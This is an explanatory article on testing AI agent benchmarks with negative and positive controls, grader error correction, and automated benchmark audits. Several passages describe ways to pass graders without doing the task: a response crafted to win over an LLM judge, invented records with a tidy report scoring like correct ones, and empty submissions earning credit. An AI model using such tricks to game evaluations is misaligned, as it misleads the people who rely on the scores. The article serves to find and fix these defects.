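A team can test an evaluation of AI models or agents by submitting entries whose correct result it already knows. It can't easily plant a known fault in a language model, as it can in a fee function by changing one symbol. An entry that ought to fail is called a negative control, and one that ought to pass is a positive control. If a negative control passes, the tasks, the grader or the harness has a defect, which the team can find before paying to run real agents.

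Suppose the shop evaluates its refund agent on 100 simulated requests, 25 of which the agent should refuse. The team could run these controls:

| Entry | What it does | Defect it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Ends every conversation without a reply or an action | Tasks that reward inaction |
| Random agent | Chooses its actions at random | Tasks that an agent can pass by luck |
| Capable agent with part of the input missing | Handles requests without access to the orders | Clues that make the orders unnecessary |
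| Known wrong solutions | Refund the wrong amount or skip the identity check | A grader that overlooks mistakes |
| Known correct solutions | Handle the request properly in several different ways | A grader that rejects good work |

If the grader only compares the final database with the expected one, the null agent will score 25%, because it changes nothing and the 25 requests that an agent should refuse require no change.

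### Agents that do nothing

Tau-bench had this defect on a larger scale. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

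An unchanged database is the right outcome in these tasks, but the grader can't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket, applied the rules and refused from one that crashed at the start.

This makes other scores on the benchmark hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 public airline tasks, and at least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%. These models may still have passed many of the tasks that require action and failed others by making forbidden changes. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks. If 19 of the 50 reward inaction, it could have passed anywhere from 8 to 27 of the 31 that require action.

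Separate scores for the two kinds of task would remove this uncertainty. A benchmark's designers could also pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one and give credit only when an agent handles both correctly, so that a null agent would score zero.

Newer benchmarks can have the same problem. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find promising drug targets in simulated medical data. One of its simulated worlds contains no real targets, so the correct answer is to nominate none. In that world, an agent can earn up to 30 points for correctly rejecting candidates, and an empty submission earns 15. The harness treats a missing submission as an empty one, and six of the eight runs that earned the 15 points had never made a submission.

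A random agent can reveal tasks that are too easy to pass by luck. *CogArena* (2026), which runs AI agents through interactive behavioural experiments, used a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script passed some checks too easily, so the designers tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. In 100 sessions with the revised benchmark, it still averaged a composite score of 31.3, partly because it got full marks for always reaching the end of the experiment. This baseline lets readers see that an agent scoring 35 has done little better than random key presses.

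### Useless answers and model judges

A judge that compares answers may also reward an entry that ignores the task. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge, its win rate was 86.5% even after the benchmark's correction for answer length. The researchers had designed the response to win, so the result shows that someone could mislead the judge, not that ordinary useless answers scored well. The result also applies only to the judges of 2024, and current ones would need to be tested separately.

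Some benchmark designers now run useless entries themselves. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing biological images, graded an empty folder on each of 16 tasks, and the outcome score was zero every time. A model judge also assesses how an agent worked. It found nothing to assess on 12 of the tasks, and on the other four it ruled on at most eight items and failed nearly all of them.

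An empty folder is worth testing because real agents crash or run out of time, though it is much easier to reject than a response written to please a judge. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply as correct when the expected answer was "N/A".

### Withhold the part that the model should need

Another useful control is a capable model that is denied information it should need. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" contradicts "Nobody is making music". Without the first sentence, a model should do little better than guessing among the three labels, which would be right about a third of the time.

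In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It chose the right label for about 67% of the items in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and 53% in its successor, MultiNLI. It could do this because crowd workers had written the second sentences, and their wording was related to the label. For contradictions, for instance, they often used words such as "no" or "nobody".

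This doesn't prove that a model given both sentences relies on those habits, but a high score no longer shows that it compared the sentences. The researchers therefore also tested several strong models on only the items the classifier got wrong, and the models were much less accurate on those. Even if the partial-input classifier had done poorly, the collection could still have been flawed, because a clue might consist of one word from each sentence.

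The same control works with other kinds of input. A team can ask a model questions about pictures without showing it the pictures, or give the refund agent the customer's message but not the order. If the agent still refunds the right amount in most tasks, the customers' messages probably contain the amount.

A very simple method can serve as a control even if it is given the whole input. In 2020, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh examined benchmarks for anomaly detection, in which software looks for unusual stretches in a series of measurements. Researchers had used these benchmarks to compare elaborate neural networks. Wu and Keogh found that a single line of code, such as one that flags unusually large jumps, could solve 316 of the 367 problems in a popular collection from Yahoo.

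Wu and Keogh searched for settings that worked on each series, so the one-line rules weren't ready-made detectors that could replace the neural networks. But when a large jump is enough to reveal an anomaly, a high score is weak evidence that a method could find a subtle one. They also noticed that the anomalies in some collections tended to come near the end of the series, so even a method that always guesses the last point could do well.

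### Fabricated work and correct work

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, used two controls to find two defects in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. In it, an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, but a script without a language model scored 96.8. The agent harness itself was retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the records, so the language model had little effect on the score.

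The other control was a set of invented records with a tidy report. It scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records. Even an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. The grader compared the submission with the agent's own description of it and never with the correct records.

Each defect concealed the other. When Zhang and colleagues corrected only the grader, all the models still tied because the agent harness was doing the task for them. When they made the models do the task themselves but kept the old grader, the grader hid the models' mistakes. After they fixed both defects, eight models scored between 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) and zero (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B).

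Positive controls are just as easy to run. BIABench submitted the reference answer for every task that had one to its grader, and each scored about 1.0. This shows that a perfect score is possible, but a grader is less likely to reject the reference answer than any other correct solution. The tests for the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, accept only solutions that use the original function name. The team should therefore also submit correct solutions by people who haven't seen the reference, and vary details that the instructions leave open.

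### Correct a score for the grader's mistakes

Known wrong and known correct entries can also be used to adjust a score. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and the true-accept rate is the share of correct answers that it passes. Since every pass is either a correct answer that the grader accepted or a wrong one that it accepted by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × true-accept rate + (1 − true rate) × false-accept rate

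Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones. The estimated share of correct answers is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 53%. Out of 100 answers, about 53 are correct, and the grader passes about 51 of these and 9 of the 47 wrong ones, for a total of 60.

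Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for scores from model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With the rates above, the grader overstates any true rate below 80% and understates any above it. It also makes agents look more alike, shrinking a true difference of 10 points to 7.5.

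The correction matters most when correct answers are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On pairs that people had already labelled, the model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 others as similar. At these rates, if the model labelled 5% of pairs as similar, only about 2% of pairs would actually be similar.

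The adjustment for guessing is a special case. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, so 25% replaces the false-accept rate. If the grader makes no other mistakes, a score of 40% corresponds to knowing (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%, of the answers. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to combine results from several tasks. On each task, it scores an uninformative answer and the reference answers, then reports how far an agent gets from the first score to the second.

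### Few controls make an uncertain correction

The true-accept and false-accept rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected score, in which *s* is the observed rate, *t* the estimated true rate, *a* the true-accept rate and *f* the false-accept rate. The number of graded tasks is *n*, and the team has run *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong controls:

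variance = [*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*a* − *f*)²

The three terms in the square brackets represent the uncertainty from the tasks, the correct controls and the wrong controls. Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment for the confidence interval. With 500 tasks and the rates from the example, it gives these results:

| Controls of each kind | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
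|---|---|
| 20 | 37% to 70% |
| 100 | 45% to 61% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 59% |

The uncorrected score would have had a misleadingly narrow interval of 56% to 64%. With 20 controls of each kind, most of the uncertainty comes from the controls, so running more tasks would hardly reduce it. Controls with wrong answers reduce the uncertainty more than correct ones in this example, so if the team can run 40 controls in total, about 25 should have wrong answers.

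With only 20 wrong answers as controls, the grader could reject them all and still have a false-accept rate as high as 14%. The estimated true rate would then be 57%, compared with 63% if the false-accept rate were zero.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it is valid only if the grader's error rates are the same on the controls as on real answers. Null agents are therefore unsuitable for this calculation. Suppose the grader accepts 2% of obviously bad controls but 20% of the mistakes that real agents make. The team would adjust the score from 60% to 62%, when the true rate is 53%. To measure the false-accept rate, the team needs wrong answers from real agents, checked by people who haven't seen the grader's verdict.

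The proportion of wrong answers among the controls can differ from the proportion in the test, because the team measures the true-accept and false-accept rates separately. But the true-accept rate must be higher than the false-accept rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. The formula divides by zero if the two rates are equal, and it turns small errors into large ones if they are close.

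The rates must also apply to every system in a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the judge's true-accept and false-accept rates was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. With a gap of 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by about 11 points. In one comparison, using the same rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

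Fiedler recommends measuring the rates for each model and treating the results with caution if the gap is small. The team can also review a random sample of each agent's passes and failures, as in the earlier example that gave an estimate of 52%. This takes more work for each new agent but doesn't rely on controls that may differ from the agent's own answers.

### Automated audits of benchmarks

Controls show that an evaluation has a defect, but someone still has to find the cause. Several groups built tools for this in 2026. Tu and colleagues used BenchGuard to find the drug-list mismatch described earlier. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*) used an agent that can open a benchmark's files and run commands. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (*EnvOS*) tested their own evaluation by damaging the records of finished runs. Shao, Chen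 and colleagues (*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*) traced how agents had earned their scores to see if they had used the intended ability.

| Audit | What it inspects | What it found | How well the findings held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment | 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and 20 of 24 problems that experts had corrected in BIXBench | The authors of ScienceAgentBench confirmed all 12 |
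| Wang and colleagues | The same material, sometimes with records of agents' runs | Major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | Human review fully upheld 73% of 56 major findings, and 91% at least in part |
| Kadu and colleagues | Whether the evaluation rejects damaged records | It accepted none of 26 damaged records in one set and 12 of 39 in another | The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in the second set |
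| Shao and colleagues | The task's rules, the run, the submission and the grader's output | Misleading credit or a related defect in 0% to 67% of runs, depending on the benchmark | On 53 runs that people had labelled, 29 of 31 flagged runs were real cases, and the audit missed 9 |

The last column mixes different kinds of evidence. Tu and colleagues found the 12 confirmed defects through their own auditing, so we can't tell from them how many others BenchGuard missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a better test because experts had corrected it independently. Five models together found 20 of the 24 corrected problems, while the best single model found 13.

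The five models also produced 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues sorted through these in under an hour. Most were minor or disputable, but 24 pointed to five likely defects that the experts had not corrected. In one task, the reference solution left out two samples without any instruction to do so, and all five models reported the omission.

If the 73% in the large audit by Wang and colleagues held for every flagged task, about 19% of the tasks would have a major problem, rather than 25.7%. This is a rough figure because the reviewed findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks and one task can have several findings. It also leaves out problems that the audit missed. The audit fully identified 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, independently corrected.

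An audit tool can make the same two kinds of mistake as a grader, so a team can test it with controls too. The team could plant a contradiction in ten sound tasks, leave ten other sound tasks alone, and count how many of each the tool flags. A person should also approve any repair to a benchmark, since changing a grader in response to a false alarm can introduce a new defect.

### Bad entries that are harder to recognise

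An evaluation can reject every bad entry its designers think of and still accept one from somebody else. The two sets of damaged records for EnvOS show this clearly. EnvOS tests agents in software that changes while they work, for instance by moving a clinic appointment after the agent has seen it. A run counts only if the change happened at the right time and the agent received the right information. Kadu and colleagues damaged copies of the records, for example by altering the time of the change, to test whether their checks would detect the damage.

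An AI model that had seen the rules but not the code specified the damage for one set of records, and the researchers carried it out. Their evaluation accepted all ten undamaged records, rejected 24 of the 26 damaged ones, and reached no verdict on the other two. With zero wrong acceptances in 26 cases, the false-accept rate is below 11% with 95% confidence, by the exact form of the rule of three.

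For the other set, a different AI agent both designed the damage and wrote the program that produced it. The evaluation accepted 12 of the 39 damaged records (31%) and rejected three of the 16 undamaged ones. It still caught 25 of the 39, while simple checks of the logs caught only 4. Some of the 12 may not be real mistakes, given the disputed verdicts. Even so, the 11% limit applied only to damage like that in the first set and did not cover cases from another source.

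A team should therefore ask someone who didn't design the evaluation to write some of the bad entries, and check that each one really ought to fail. It should also include entries that are nearly right. For a refund of 40 euros, the shop could test these:

| Entry | Mistake |
|---|---|
| No refund | The agent did nothing |
| A refund of 80 euros | The amount is clearly wrong |
| A refund of 40.01 euros | The amount is slightly wrong |
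| Two refunds of 20 euros, one to another customer | The total is right, but part of it went to the wrong person |
| A refund of 40 euros to the right customer before the identity check | Only the order of the steps is wrong |

If the grader rejects the first four and accepts the last, the team can still use the grader to measure whether customers get the right refund, but not whether the agent follows the procedure. When someone later finds a bad result that the evaluation passed, the team should add that result to the controls.
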